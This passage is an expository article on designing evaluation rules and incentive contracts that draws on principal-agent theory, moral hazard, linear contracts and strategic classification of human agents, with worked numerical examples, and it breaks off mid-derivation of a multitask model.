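# Designing evaluation rules that produce desired effort: from principal-agent theory to classifiers

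## Why can an evaluator not simply reward the right kind of effort?

An evaluation rule turns what an observer can see about a person into a score or a decision. Exams, credit scores, hiring filters and bonus schemes all contain one. People who know they face such a rule change their behaviour to do better under it, and the designer usually values some of those changes more than others. A student facing an exam, for example, may learn the subject or smuggle in notes. The theory of evaluation rules studies how to choose a rule that leads people to make the effort the designer wants, when the designer sees only the results of that effort. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s under the names "principal-agent theory" and "moral hazard". Computer scientists took it up later, as lenders, employers and schools began to rely on classifiers, which are programs that sort people into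 categories such as "approve" and "deny".

### The classroom

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, illustrate the problem with a classroom example. A teacher wants students to study but can base their final grades only on a test score and a homework score. Studying raises both scores, cheating on the test raises only the test score, and copying homework answers from the internet raises only the homework score.

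The teacher is the *evaluator*, or *principal* in economics, and sets the rule. The student is the *agent*, who receives the score and chooses how to respond to the rule. Studying, cheating and copying are *actions*. The student has limited effort to divide among them, and an *effort profile* lists how much goes into each. Studying all evening is one profile, and splitting the evening equally between studying and copying is another. The two scores are *features*, which are observable quantities that effort changes and the rule takes as input. The *evaluation rule* is the formula for the final grade, such as a weighted average of the test and homework scores. A weighted sum of the features with no negative weights, like this one, is a *linear rule*. A *monotone rule* is any rule under which higher features never lower the grade, whether or not it is a weighted sum.

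The teacher announces the formula, the student decides how to spend effort, and the teacher then applies the formula to the resulting scores. The student's *best response* is the effort profile that earns the highest grade under the announced formula, since the model assumes the student has no interest in learning for its own sake. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. Because the teacher moves first, she can work out how a student would respond to each possible formula and choose the one that produces the effort she likes best.

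Effort that raises the true quality being assessed, as studying raises what a student knows, is usually called *improvement*, while effort that raises only the score, such as cheating or copying, is called *gaming*. The distinction is less clear outside this example. Daniel Koretz, a writer on educational testing whom Kleinberg and Raghavan quote, lists seven kinds of test preparation: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. He writes that advocates of high-stakes tests want the first three. Coaching and alignment fall somewhere between improvement and gaming.

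*Desirable effort* is distinct from improvement because it means whatever effort the evaluator wants to see, and evaluators can be wrong. An employer may reward punctuality, believing that it makes workers more productive. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020), which defines improvement causally, cites evidence against that belief.

### Remedies that fall short

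If the teacher could watch the student all evening, she could give the top grade for studying and nothing for anything else. Economists call this a forcing contract, and Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, remark that it would trivially solve the moral hazard problem if the principal could observe effort. But the teacher sees only two scores, and one student may earn good scores by studying while another gets the same scores by cheating and copying. Any reward she attaches to the scores goes to both students. An invigilator in the exam hall helps by making cheating less productive, but the teacher still has to base the grade on scores.

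The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular account of the work for which Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the economics prize, says the difficulty arises only when both the parties' interests conflict and one party cannot fully observe the other's actions. An insurer who saw every careless act could cover all true accidents in full and refuse to pay for recklessness. If customers were just as careful with insurance as without it, the insurer would not need to monitor them.

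Hiding the formula does not reliably stop students from aiming at what counts. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) write in *Strategic Classification*, "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem". Rules leak, and outsiders can often infer them from the resulting decisions. The German credit score SCHUFA has a secret formula, and a crowdsourcing project has gathered data from the public to try to reconstruct it. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

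*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021), which describes the SCHUFA case, also measures how secrecy affects a firm's prediction error. It defines the price of opacity as the firm's error when customers respond to their guess at the rule, minus its error when they respond to the real rule. Customers who adapt move just far enough to pass, so they gather near the line between acceptance and rejection. A small mistake about where that line is can then put many of them on the wrong side of it, because the firm designed its rule for people who know where the line is. In experiments on synthetic data and loan requests, the price was sometimes large, though it could also be negative, meaning that secrecy helped. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who arrive one after another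 and respond to an average of past rules, much as university applicants go by earlier cut-off scores. Hiding the current rule can multiply the evaluator's worst-case number of mistakes in this setting too.

I would be wrong to conclude from this that full openness always wins.

 

Revealing the whole rule is not always best, however. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, construct cases in which the evaluator classifies most accurately by revealing only part of the rule, enough for qualified people to pass but not enough for unqualified ones. For example, a firm might tell applicants only that the interview will cover lists and binary trees. Ederer and colleagues argue for making the weights uncertain. If a teacher announces that a coin toss will decide whether the test or the homework counts for more, a student who dislikes risk will work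 on both. In some settings this works better than every open linear scheme. It also exposes the agent to more risk, so an employer has to pay higher wages. The lottery itself is public, which makes this approach very different from keeping the rule secret.

The teacher could also base the grade on something the student can no longer change, such as last year's marks. Students couldn't game that grade, but they would also have no reason to study for it. Kleinberg and Raghavan reject such rules on this ground, because an assessment can motivate people as well as rank them.

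### Two traditions

Economists first studied this problem through pay. An employer wants to buy effort but cannot observe it, so the contract has to tie pay to results. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard model. The principal (the employer) sets a payment for each possible outcome, and the agent (the worker) then chooses an action and bears its cost. The outcome depends partly on chance, so a good outcome is evidence of hard work but not proof of it.

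The computer scientists who founded *strategic classification*, the study of classifiers whose subjects respond to them, worried instead about people gaming the classifier. Hardt and colleagues start from the finding that the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents would soon buy books without reading them. Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between Jury, who publishes a classifier, and Contestant, who sees it and may alter the input at a cost. Jury succeeds when the classifier's verdict on the altered input matches the correct verdict on the original. Contestant alters the input whenever acceptance is worth more than the change costs.

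A made-up example shows how Jury, here a school, should play. Suppose that children deserve admission if their families already own at least 51 books, and that a family will buy up to 39 more to get a child in. A cut-off at 51 books would admit everyone who started with 12 or more. A cut-off at 90 admits exactly the families who started with 51 or more, because no other family will buy enough books to reach it. The school then gets every decision right, but deserving families that started with fewer than 90 books have to buy more just to get their children in. Miller and colleagues call such classifiers unduly conservative.

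For costs as simple as the price of books, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, they prove that closely approximating the best accuracy is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can find even locally optimal classifiers, roughly those that no small change would improve, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal.

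Jury's accuracy is measured against Contestant's original input, so every change counts as manipulation. This is reasonable when the change is buying books that nobody reads. But a pupil who responds to an entrance exam by learning algebra also counts as having gamed the exam, which is a problem for anyone who cares about effort. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) describes how the field has since widened. Research on robustness keeps the original aim of accuracy despite gaming, but there is now also research on fairness between people who differ in their capacity to adapt, and on responses that leave a person better qualified.

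Kleinberg and Raghavan combined the two traditions, keeping the published rule that acts on features and taking from economics the aim of inducing effort that nobody can see. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) credits them as the first to consider learning when agents genuinely improve their features as well as manipulate them. In the standard economic model, effort is hard to infer because luck also affects the outcome. In the classroom example, effort is hard to infer even without luck. An evening of study always yields the same two scores, but some mixture of cheating and copying may yield them too, and observing those scores more often would not help the teacher tell the two apart. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which some monotone rule can make a chosen effort profile a best response, and shows that whenever a monotone rule can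 do this, a linear rule can too.

All of this work deals with three questions. The first is what effort an evaluator can produce at all. If cheating and copying are easy enough, perhaps no grading formula leads to study. The second is what rule produces that effort, and whether it can be as simple as a weighted sum. The third is what the evaluator must know beforehand. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how effort turns into scores and which effort to encourage, as a teacher does, but a lender or an employer may know neither.

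### Linear programs and their duals

Two proofs in this literature, one about contracts and one about classifiers, rest on a piece of mathematics that a shopping problem can explain. A *linear program* is the task of making a weighted sum as small or as large as possible while other weighted sums stay within given limits. Suppose a cook needs at least 8 units of protein and 9 units of iron. A portion of beans costs 4 dollars and holds 2 units of protein and 1 of iron. A portion of spinach costs 7 dollars and holds 1 unit of protein and 3 of iron. With $b$ portions of beans and $s$ of spinach, the cook's program is

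$$\min\ 4b + 7s \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2b + s \ge 8,\quad b + 3s \ge 9,\quad b, s \ge 0.$$

Meeting both needs would take 9 portions of beans alone, for 36 dollars, or 8 portions of spinach alone, for 56 dollars. Three portions of beans and two of spinach meet both needs exactly, for 26 dollars.

To be sure that no cheaper basket exists, imagine a merchant who sells protein and iron as powders, at prices $p$ and $q$ per unit. The merchant wants to earn as much as possible from the cook's needs, but cannot charge more for the contents of a portion of food than the food itself costs, or the cook will buy the food. The merchant's program is

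$$\max\ 8p + 9q \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2p + q \le 4,\quad p + 3q \le 7,\quad p, q \ge 0.$$

This is the *dual* of the cook's program. It has one price for each of the cook's needs and one limit for each food. Any prices within the limits put a floor under the cook's bill, because

$$4b + 7s \ \ge\ (2p+q)b + (p+3q)s \ =\ p(2b+s) + q(b+3s) \ \ge\ 8p + 9q.$$

Prices of 1 dollar for protein and 2 dollars for iron respect both limits and bring in 26 dollars. The cook's basket also costs 26 dollars, so the cook cannot spend less and the merchant cannot earn more. In general, whenever a linear program has a best solution, its dual has one with the same value. If the merchant's earnings could grow without bound, no basket could satisfy the cook's needs.

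In Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof, actions replace the foods, effort replaces money, features replace the nutrients, and the weights of a linear rule replace the merchant's prices. Dütting and colleagues give a similar pair of programs for contracts, with payments as the unknowns, and use the unbounded case to identify actions that no contract can bring about.

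## How does economics pay for effort that cannot be seen?

Paying by results makes a worker's income depend partly on luck. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, write that pay both allocates risk and rewards productive work, and that these functions conflict when the worker dislikes risk. Tying pay more closely to results brings more effort, but the worker bears more risk and wants a higher average wage in return. Economists first worked out how to share the risk and later added the cost of effort.

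### Sharing a risky payoff

*The Economic Theory of Agency* (Ross, 1973) stated the problem in an early general form. An agent chooses an act $e$ on the principal's behalf. The payoff $w$ depends on the act and on a random state of the world, such as the weather, which the agent does not know when he chooses. The two have agreed beforehand on a *fee schedule* $f$, which sets the agent's fee for each possible payoff, and the principal keeps $w-f$. The agent has a utility function $G$ and picks the act with the highest expected value of $G[f]$. The principal, whose utility function is $U$, foresees his choice and picks the schedule with the highest expected value of $U[w-f]$.

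Although the principal can foresee the agent's choice, Ross explains that she does not just give him an order because checking whether he obeys would be too expensive. Ross also sets forcing contracts aside because they would make the theory much less interesting.

Suppose for a moment that the two only want to divide the payoff efficiently, so that no other schedule would help one of them without hurting the other. The schedule must then satisfy

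$$U'[w-f]=\lambda\, G'[f]$$

at every payoff, where $\lambda$ is a constant that reflects how much weight the agent's interests carry. The left side is the utility that the principal loses by giving up one more dollar, and $G'[f]$ is the utility that the agent gains from it. The ratio between them has to be the same in good years and bad. If an extra dollar mattered relatively more to the agent in bad years, both could gain by moving part of his fee from good years to bad ones. When the principal does not mind risk at all, $U'$ is constant, so $G'$ must be constant too, and a risk-averse agent receives a flat fee.

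Efficiency alone does not ensure that the agent acts as the principal would like. For that Ross uses a *similarity condition*,

$$U[w-f]=a\,G[f]+b,\qquad a>0,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Multiplying someone's utilities by a positive number, or adding a number to all of them, does not change which gambles that person prefers. Under this condition the principal and the agent therefore rank all acts in the same order, and the agent freely chooses the act that the principal wants.

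Ross shows that any two of efficiency, similarity and linearity imply the third, where a linear fee is a fixed sum plus a constant fraction of the payoff. But few pairs of people can have all three, because the principal's risk tolerance, $-U'/U''$, and the agent's, $-G'/G''$, must be straight-line functions of wealth with the same slope. For example, suppose the principal's risk tolerance is 3 at every level of wealth and the agent's is 1, so that $U(x)=-e^{-x/3}$ and $G(x)=-e^{-x}$. If the agent receives a quarter of the payoff, both utilities equal $-e^{-w/4}$, so the parties agree about every act, and the split is also efficient.

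For other pairs, the need to motivate the agent usually makes the best schedule inefficient. Ross found exceptions that hold whatever the parties' attitudes to risk, including problems where the agent must estimate an unknown quantity and the payoff depends on the size of his error.

Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, point out that Ross's model leaves out the agent's dislike of effort. Ross's agent cares about an act only through its effect on his fee, so his incentives diverge from the principal's only because the two feel differently about risk. On a flat fee he would be indifferent between all acts and might as well do what the principal wants, whereas a worker who finds work tiring would do as little as possible.

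### When effort is costly

Michael Spence and Richard Zeckhauser had studied hidden actions in insurance in 1971, and James Mirrlees built the cost of effort into a general model in the mid-1970s. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, extended Mirrlees's model. The agent's utility is now $G[f]-V(e)$, where $V$ is the burden of effort and rises with $e$. Effort shifts the probability density of the payoff, $p(w\mid e)$, towards higher values. The principal has to offer enough for the agent to accept, and the effort she plans for has to be the effort he would choose. In Ross's notation, Holmström's best schedule satisfies

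$$\frac{U'[w-f]}{G'[f]}=\lambda+\mu\,\frac{p_e(w\mid e)}{p(w\mid e)},$$

where $p_e$ is the rate at which the density changes as effort rises.

Without the last term, this is Ross's efficiency condition. The fraction in that term is the proportional change in the likelihood of payoff $w$ when the agent works slightly harder. Holmström proves that $\mu$ is positive, so the agent receives more than efficient risk-sharing would give him for payoffs that hard work makes more likely, and less for payoffs it makes less likely. The principal therefore always gives up some efficient risk-sharing to get more effort. She pays as if she were inferring effort from results, although in the model she can already work out what a rational agent will do.

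Holmström gives the example of a repairman whose effort $e$ equals the average time until a machine next breaks down. The owner is indifferent to risk and earns one dollar per unit of running time $w$. The repairman receives a fee $f$, and his utility is $2\sqrt{f}-e^2$. Their combined welfare gives his utility a weight of $\lambda=\tfrac12$. If the owner could see his effort, she would pay a flat fee of $\tfrac14$ and require an effort of 1. When effort is hidden, a flat fee would get her no effort. Her best schedule is then $f=(\tfrac14+\tfrac{w}{2})^2$, and the repairman responds with an effort of $\tfrac12$. He gets $\tfrac1{16}$ if the machine fails immediately and more than $\tfrac14$ if it runs for longer than average. Combined welfare falls from $\tfrac34$ to $\tfrac9{16}$.

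Holmström's model assumes in effect that the range of possible payoffs does not depend on effort. Without that assumption, a low payoff could prove that the agent fell short. Suppose the payoff equals effort plus a random number between 0 and 1. If the planned effort is 5, a payoff of 4.9 proves that the agent did less than planned. The principal can then attach a severe penalty to every payoff below 5 and share risk efficiently above it. The agent will make the planned effort and never suffer the penalty.

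Holmström also asks when the principal should base pay on something besides the payoff. Suppose the machine can fail because of a part that the repairman does not control, and the owner can find out which part failed. She should then pay him more, for the same running time, when the failure was outside his control. In general, an extra signal has value exactly when the payoff and the signal together give more information about effort than the payoff alone. Even a very noisy signal can then make both parties better off if it costs nothing to collect. The theorem does not measure how much better off they would be, so a weak signal may not be worth collecting.

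All this assumes that the agent dislikes risk. Harris and Raviv prove that if he does not, the principal gains nothing from monitoring him. She can take a fixed sum and let him keep the rest of the payoff, which in effect sells him the business. He then bears the whole loss if he slacks, and the risk does not bother him. But few salespeople could afford to buy the company they work for. Later models often let the agent be indifferent to risk but forbid negative payments, an assumption that economists call *limited liability*. If the agent dislikes risk or has limited liability, selling him the business no longer solves the principal's problem.

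### One program for each action

Holmström derives his formula using a shortcut that can fail. Instead of requiring that the agent's effort be the best available, he requires only that the agent's payoff have zero slope at that effort. This can also be true at a lower local maximum or at a minimum, so the principal may plan for an effort that the agent would never choose. Holmström acknowledges that he has to assume the agent's best effort is unique, and that this is hard to verify except in specific problems. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, the original result on extra signals relies on the same shortcut.

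Mirrlees had shown that the shortcut is generally invalid. *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Grossman and Hart, 1983; often cited as 1992, the date of a reprint) avoids it by splitting the problem into two steps. The principal first finds, for each action, the cheapest payment scheme under which the agent would choose it. She then picks the action with the largest benefit after subtracting the cost of its scheme.

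The search for the cheapest scheme is easier if the principal thinks in terms of the agent's utility instead of money. Let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that action $i$ leads to outcome $j$, let $c_i$ be the action's cost to the agent, and let $u_j$ be the utility that he gets from his pay at outcome $j$. He prefers action $i$ to another action $k$ if

$$\sum_j q_{ij}u_j-c_i\ \ge\ \sum_j q_{kj}u_j-c_k.$$

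Each such condition is linear in the unknowns $u_j$, and so is the condition that the agent accept the job. The cost of providing the utilities is convex, because each extra unit of utility takes more money than the last. The principal therefore minimises a convex function under linear constraints, which is a well-understood problem. Because the constraints compare the action with every alternative, the action is the agent's best choice. The method requires that the agent's effort not change his attitude to gambles over income.

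A made-up example shows both steps. A worker's utility from a payment is the square root of the payment, and his next best job would give him a utility of 1. Working hard lowers his utility by 1 unit and raises the chance of success from $\tfrac14$ to $\tfrac34$. He will work hard only if the pay for success gives him at least 2 more units of utility than the pay for failure, and he will take the job only if his pay gives him at least 2 units on average. The cheapest way to meet both conditions is to give him 2.5 units for success and 0.5 for failure, through payments of 6.25 and 0.25, which average 4.75. If the employer could see him work, a flat payment of 4 would be enough. If he did not have to work hard, he would accept a payment of 1.

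Hard work raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, so hidden effort is worth paying for only if half the value of a success exceeds 3.75, meaning a success is worth more than 7.5. If she could observe the effort, half the value would need to exceed only 3, so a success would need to be worth more than 6. When a success is worth between 6 and 7.5, she goes without effort that she would pay for if she could see it.

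If the agent is indifferent to risk, utility and money are the same, and each program becomes linear. Dütting and colleagues work through an example in their survey of contract theory. The action names here are added for readability.

| Action | Chance of reward 0 | Chance of reward 1 | Chance of reward 7 | Expected reward | Cost to agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
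| Moderate work | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hard work | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 | 2 |

The principal receives the reward and pays the agent $t_0$, $t_1$ or $t_7$, depending on which reward occurs. No payment may be negative, and the agent settles ties in her favour. He prefers hard work to moderate work if

$$\tfrac16t_1+\tfrac56t_7-2\ \ge\ \tfrac12t_1+\tfrac12t_7-1,$$

which simplifies to $t_7-t_1\ge 3$. The cheapest way to satisfy this is to pay 3 when the reward is 7 and nothing otherwise, at an average cost of $\tfrac56\times3=2.5$. The dual program confirms that nothing cheaper works. Multiplying the condition by $\tfrac56$ gives $\tfrac56t_7-\tfrac56t_1\ge2.5$, and the average payment exceeds the left side by exactly $t_1$, which cannot be negative.

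Under the contract $(0,0,3)$, the principal keeps $6-2.5=3.5$ on average. The cheapest contract for moderate work costs her 1, which just covers the agent's cost of effort, and leaves her 3. She earns nothing if he idles, so she does best to pay for hard work. On average, the agent is then paid 0.5 more than his effort costs him. She cannot recover this surplus by fining him for bad results, because payments cannot be negative.

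Now suppose the principal must pay a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the reward. The agent gets 0 from idling, $4\alpha-1$ from moderate work and $6\alpha-2$ from hard work. He starts moderate work when $\alpha$ reaches $\tfrac14$, which leaves the principal $\tfrac34\times4=3$, and hard work when it reaches $\tfrac12$, which leaves her $\tfrac12\times6=3$. No linear contract gives her more than 3. At $\alpha=\tfrac12$ the payments are 0, 0.5 and 3.5. The two higher payments still differ by 3, so the incentive to work hard is no stronger than under the optimal contract, but she pays half a dollar more in each case.

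### Which actions can a contract bring about?

Economists call an action *implementable* if some payment scheme makes it a best choice for the agent. Not every action is implementable. Dütting and colleagues credit *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* (Hermalin and Katz, 1991) with a test that identifies implementable actions without searching through possible payment schemes. An action is implementable unless some mixture of the other actions produces each outcome with the same probability at a lower average cost to the agent.

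Suppose that the agent in the example can also do steady work, which gives reward 1 with probability $\tfrac13$ and reward 7 with probability $\tfrac23$. An agent who tosses a fair coin to choose between moderate and hard work produces the same probabilities at an average cost of 1.5. No contract can induce steady work if it costs 1.6, but some contract can if it costs 1.4. Whether a contract can induce an action does not depend on the principal's rewards, so an action can be very valuable to her and still be impossible to induce.

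One half of the proof shows that no contract can make the agent choose action $i$ if a mixture of actions produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities at a lower average cost to him. Under any contract, the mixture earns the same expected pay as action $i$. Since it costs less, it leaves the agent better off on average, so at least one action in the mixture must be better for him than action $i$.

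The other half uses linear programming. Suppose that no contract implements action $i$. Then no payments $t_j\ge0$ satisfy

$$\sum_j (q_{ij}-q_{kj})\,t_j\ \ge\ c_i-c_k\qquad\text{for every other action }k.$$

Treat this as a linear program that has constraints but nothing to minimise. Its dual has one multiplier $\lambda_k\ge0$ for each other action and takes the form

$$\max\ \sum_k\lambda_k(c_i-c_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_k\lambda_k(q_{ij}-q_{kj})\le0\ \text{ for every outcome }j.$$

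Setting every multiplier to zero satisfies the dual's constraints. When a program has no solution but its dual does, the dual's value can grow without limit, so some choice of multipliers makes it positive. Each action's probabilities sum to 1, so the left sides of the constraints add up to zero over all outcomes. Since each left side is zero or less, each must be exactly zero, which means $\sum_k\lambda_kq_{ij}=\sum_k\lambda_kq_{kj}$ for every outcome. Dividing each multiplier by their total gives weights $\gamma_k$ that add up to 1, and the mixture with these weights has the same outcome probabilities as action $i$. Its average cost is below $c_i$ because the dual's value is positive, so it is the cheaper mixture that the test describes.

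*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) gives a stricter version for contracts under which a better outcome never lowers the agent's pay. Such a contract cannot bring about an action if some mixture of other actions costs the agent less and is at least as likely to reach or exceed every outcome level. The mixture no longer has to match the action's outcomes exactly, because an agent who exceeds them earns at least as much. Kleinberg and Raghavan's test for classifiers has much the same form, with effort in place of cost and features in place of outcomes.

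### Pay that falls when results improve

An optimal contract can pay the agent less for a better outcome. In one example from *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, the principal's reward can be 1, 1.1, 4.9, 5, 5.1 or 5.2, and the optimal payments to the agent are roughly 0, 0, 0.15, 3.93, 2.04 and 0, respectively. A salesperson on this contract who was about to bring in 5.2 would earn more by cancelling an order and reporting 5.

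The principal pays for evidence of the action she wants, and the highest reward is not always the best evidence. She wants the third action, which costs the agent 2 and usually leads to rewards of 4.9 or 5, with a one-in-four chance of 5.1. The fourth action costs him 2.2 and raises the expected reward by only 0.1, so she does not want it. A reward of 5.2 occurs only under the fourth action, and a reward of 5.1 is more likely under the fourth than under the third. Paying generously for those rewards would draw the agent into the fourth action, whose extra cost exceeds the extra reward it brings. If pay has to rise with the reward, the third action becomes more expensive to obtain.

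Assuming that higher results are always better evidence of higher effort does not guarantee that pay rises with results. Economists call this assumption the *monotone likelihood ratio property*: for any two actions, the ratio of an outcome's probability under the higher-effort action to its probability under the lower-effort one rises with the outcome. The four actions in this example are a counterexample, since they already have the property. *Monotonicity of Second-Best Optimal Contracts* (Monahan and Vemuri, 1987) proves that the property does ensure rising pay in Grossman and Hart's model when there are only three outcomes, and reports an error in an example that had led Grossman and Hart to require more. *Monotonicity of optimal contracts without the first-order approach* (Ke and Ryan, 2017) describes existing results as requiring both this property and further conditions that make Holmström's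 shortcut valid.

Optimal contracts are also sensitive to errors in the principal's beliefs. Under the contract $(0,0,3)$ the agent nets 0.5 from either moderate or hard work, and he works hard only because he settles ties in the principal's favour. If hard work really costs him 2.01, he switches to moderate work and the principal's average takings drop from 3.5 to 2.5. Under a linear contract that gives him a share of exactly one half, the same error reduces her takings from 3 to 2. But a higher share in a linear contract never moves the agent to an action with a lower expected reward, so a principal who is unsure can offer slightly more than she thinks necessary and lose only slightly more. With a complicated contract, raising one payment may push the agent towards an action that she does not want.

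### The case for linear contracts

Commissions, royalties and profit shares are all roughly linear, and economists have offered several explanations for their popularity. One comes from Holmström and Milgrom's 1987 paper, *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*. In its model, the agent works over time, sees his results accumulate and can change his effort at any moment. His effort sets the average rate of progress, to which random noise of constant size is added. He has constant risk tolerance, as in the numerical example for Ross's model, and bears the cost of effort in money. Under these assumptions, the best contract is linear in the final total.

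An agent with constant risk tolerance feels the same about the risks ahead whatever has happened so far, so the principal faces the same problem at every moment and wants to offer the same incentive. A constant reward for each unit of progress adds up to linear pay. A bonus for reaching an annual target is worse, because a salesperson who reaches it in June can rest until December.

The size of the share follows from a short calculation. Let an effort of $e$ cost the agent $ke^2/2$, let $r$ be his aversion to risk (one divided by his risk tolerance), and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise. With a share $\alpha$ he chooses $e=\alpha/k$, and bearing the risk costs him the equivalent of $r\alpha^2\sigma^2/2$ in money. The total value to both parties is

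$$\frac{\alpha}{k}-\frac{\alpha^2}{2k}-\frac{r\alpha^2\sigma^2}{2},\qquad\text{which is largest at}\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+rk\sigma^2}.$$

If $rk\sigma^2=1$, the agent should get half of each extra dollar. If the variance doubles, the agent should get a third, so incentives should be weaker when results are noisier. The exact result depends on the special assumptions, but Holmström and Milgrom suspected a broader reason for what they called "the great robustness of linear rules based on aggregates" (quoted by Dütting and colleagues).

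Gabriel Carroll made the idea of robustness precise in *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015). In his model, the principal knows the costs and outcome probabilities of some of the agent's actions, but nothing about any others the agent may have. Both parties are indifferent to risk, and payments cannot be negative. Carroll proves that a linear contract is best if the principal judges each contract by the least it could bring her, whatever the unknown actions are.

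The value of a linear contract in this situation is easy to see. Suppose that a known action has expected reward $R$ and cost $c$. With a share $\alpha$ the agent can secure $\alpha R-c$ by taking it, so he will do something else only if it leaves him at least as much. His average pay is therefore at least $\alpha R-c$ whatever he does. Since he receives a fraction $\alpha$ of the reward, the principal keeps $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ dollars for every dollar that he earns. Her average takings cannot fall below

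$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,(\alpha R-c).$$

In the example with three actions, this floor is highest when $\alpha$ is about 0.58, where it is about 1.07. The contract $(0,0,3)$ can leave the principal with less. If the agent knows a trick that takes no effort and produces the reward of 7 slightly more than one time in six, and nothing otherwise, it earns him slightly over 0.5. He prefers that to hard work, and the principal gets only about 0.67. If there are no such tricks, a share of 0.58 leaves her about 2.54 instead of the 3.5 she would get from $(0,0,3)$. A principal who has good reason to think that she knows all the agent's options should not accept that loss. Carroll does not mean the model quite literally either, and sees its main contribution as showing how a principal can secure a guarantee while knowing very little.

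*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* proves a similar theorem for a principal who knows every action, its cost and its expected reward, but not how the rewards are distributed around that expectation. Both parties are again indifferent to risk, payments cannot be negative, and a reward of zero is possible. A linear contract again gives the principal the best worst-case profit. Its average payment depends only on the expected reward, so she can calculate her expected profit without knowing the distribution.

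Other contracts expose the principal to an unfavorable distribution of rewards. Suppose the payment for some middling reward lies above the straight line from the payment for the lowest reward to the payment for the highest. The action she would obtain by paying along the line might lead to middling rewards, while every other action leads only to the extremes. The agent would still take that action, but she would pay more for it than the line requires. If the middling payment lies below the line, that action might instead lead only to the extremes and every other action to middling rewards, which leaves her no better off than the line would. She can therefore consider only straight lines, and she does better still by dropping any fixed payment the agent would receive at a reward of zero.

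Dütting and colleagues also ask how much a principal can lose by using a linear contract when she does know everything. They compare the best contract of any kind with the best linear one, assuming that both parties are risk-neutral and payments cannot be negative. With $n$ actions, the best contract earns her at most $n$ times as much as the best linear one, and in some cases the ratio comes arbitrarily close to $n$. If the highest expected reward is $H$ times the lowest, the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to $\log H$. The same holds if the highest cost is $H$ times the lowest. If only the number of possible outcomes is limited, the ratio can be arbitrarily large with three or more outcomes.

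We can prove the bound of $n$ by raising the agent's share gradually from 0 to 1 and listing the actions he takes along the way. When he switches from one action to the next, he is indifferent between them, so the whole gain in welfare (expected reward minus cost) goes to the principal. The gain therefore cannot exceed her payoff from the new action. Adding up the steps, the welfare of the last action is at most the sum of her payoffs at these steps, and hence at most $n$ times the largest of them. When the share reaches 1, the agent receives the entire reward and so chooses the action with the highest welfare. No contract can bring the principal more than that welfare, because she has to cover the agent's cost.

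In the worst cases, rewards grow enormously while welfare hardly changes. Suppose three actions have guaranteed rewards of 1, 10 and 100 and costs of 0, 8.1 and 97.2. The principal must offer the agent a 0.9 share of the reward to get the second action and a 0.99 share to get the third. She keeps exactly 1 whichever action she induces. If she instead pays 97.2 for a reward of 100 and nothing otherwise, she keeps 2.8. Stretching the rewards further brings the ratio of this payoff to the payoff from offering a share arbitrarily close to 3.

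These bounds offer little practical reassurance. If expected rewards range from 1 to just under 1,000, the proof guarantees only that the best linear contract earns at least a twentieth of what the optimal contract would. The bounds are more useful for showing that linear contracts can do very badly only when there are many actions and both rewards and costs vary enormously. Allowing any monotone contract doesn't solve the problem, since with $n$ actions the best one can still earn as little as $1/(n-1)$ of what the optimal contract earns.

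All of these arguments assume that the principal can observe the outcome she wants and base pay on it. A sales manager is close to that position, since she pays commission on revenue, which is most of what the company wants from its salespeople. A teacher who grades on test and homework scores is much further from it.

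## What happens when there are several kinds of effort and the measure misses some?

School reformers have often proposed paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder. Opponents prefer a fixed salary because they expect teachers paid by test scores to drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom open their 1991 paper with this dispute and show that the opponents can be right even if the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to money. Pay motivates effort and shares risk in the single-task models, but in a job with several parts it also directs the worker's attention among them.

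### A bonus for each task

The agent now chooses a list of efforts $t=(t_1,\dots,t_n)$, one for each task. These bring the principal an expected benefit $B(t)$ and cost the agent $C(t)$. The principal sees a noisy measure of each effort, $x_i=t_i+\varepsilon_i$, and the matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances of the noise. She pays a fixed sum $\beta$ plus a bonus of $\alpha_i$ for each unit of $x_i$. The agent's aversion to risk is a constant $r$, so bearing the risk in his pay costs him the equivalent of $\tfrac r2\alpha^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\alpha$ in money. His payoff is

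$$\alpha^{\mathsf T}t+\beta-C(t)-\tfrac r2\,\alpha^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\alpha .$$

The principal keeps $B(t)-\alpha^{\mathsf T}t-\beta$ on average. When we add the two payoffs, the wage cancels and leaves a total surplus of

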